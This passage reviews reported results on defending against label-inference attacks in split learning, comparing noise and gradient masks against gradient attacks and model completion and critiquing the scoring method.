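Their results are for logistic regression, a simple one-layer model, on credit data. Without masking, the model had an AUC of 73.2. The gradient attacks infer labels from the gradients the bank sends, while model completion uses the layers the shop has trained.

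| Mask | Gradient attacks: leak | Loss | Score | Model completion: leak | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep only the largest gradients | 11.6 | 11.2 | 0 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Noise adjusted to each record | 19.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 21.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Laplace noise | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 0.8 | 4 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

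Noise nearly stops the gradient attacks and lowers accuracy by less than a point, but it barely affects model completion. Noise strong enough to stop the shop's layers from separating good customers from bad ones would also ruin the model. On CIFAR-10, when the party with the labels had no features of its own, every mask scored 0 against model completion. Gaussian noise reduced the leak from 42.8 to 14.3 points but lowered accuracy by 25.1 points.

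None of the five masks scored 5 with logistic regression. Kang and colleagues conclude that a noticeable loss of utility is inevitable without cryptography, which they recommend where speed is not crucial. But their results with neural networks are more favourable. On one balanced dataset, Marvell, which chooses its noise to make the gradients for the two labels look alike, limited the leak from gradient attacks to 2 points and reduced utility by only 0.1 points.

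A high score does not always mean that the mask works. On one set of medical images, model completion gained only 5.1 points without a mask, so using no mask scored 4, the same as each of the six masks tested. The framework has been applied to label inference and, without the combined score, to reconstruction, but not to membership inference.

The scores can also overstate how well a mask works because Kang and colleagues choose its best strength separately for each group of attacks. On one unbalanced dataset, Gaussian noise scored 4 against gradient attacks with a loss of 0.7 points, and 2 against model completion with a loss of 2.5 points. A bank has to pick one strength for both kinds of attack, so the noise would score 2 at most.
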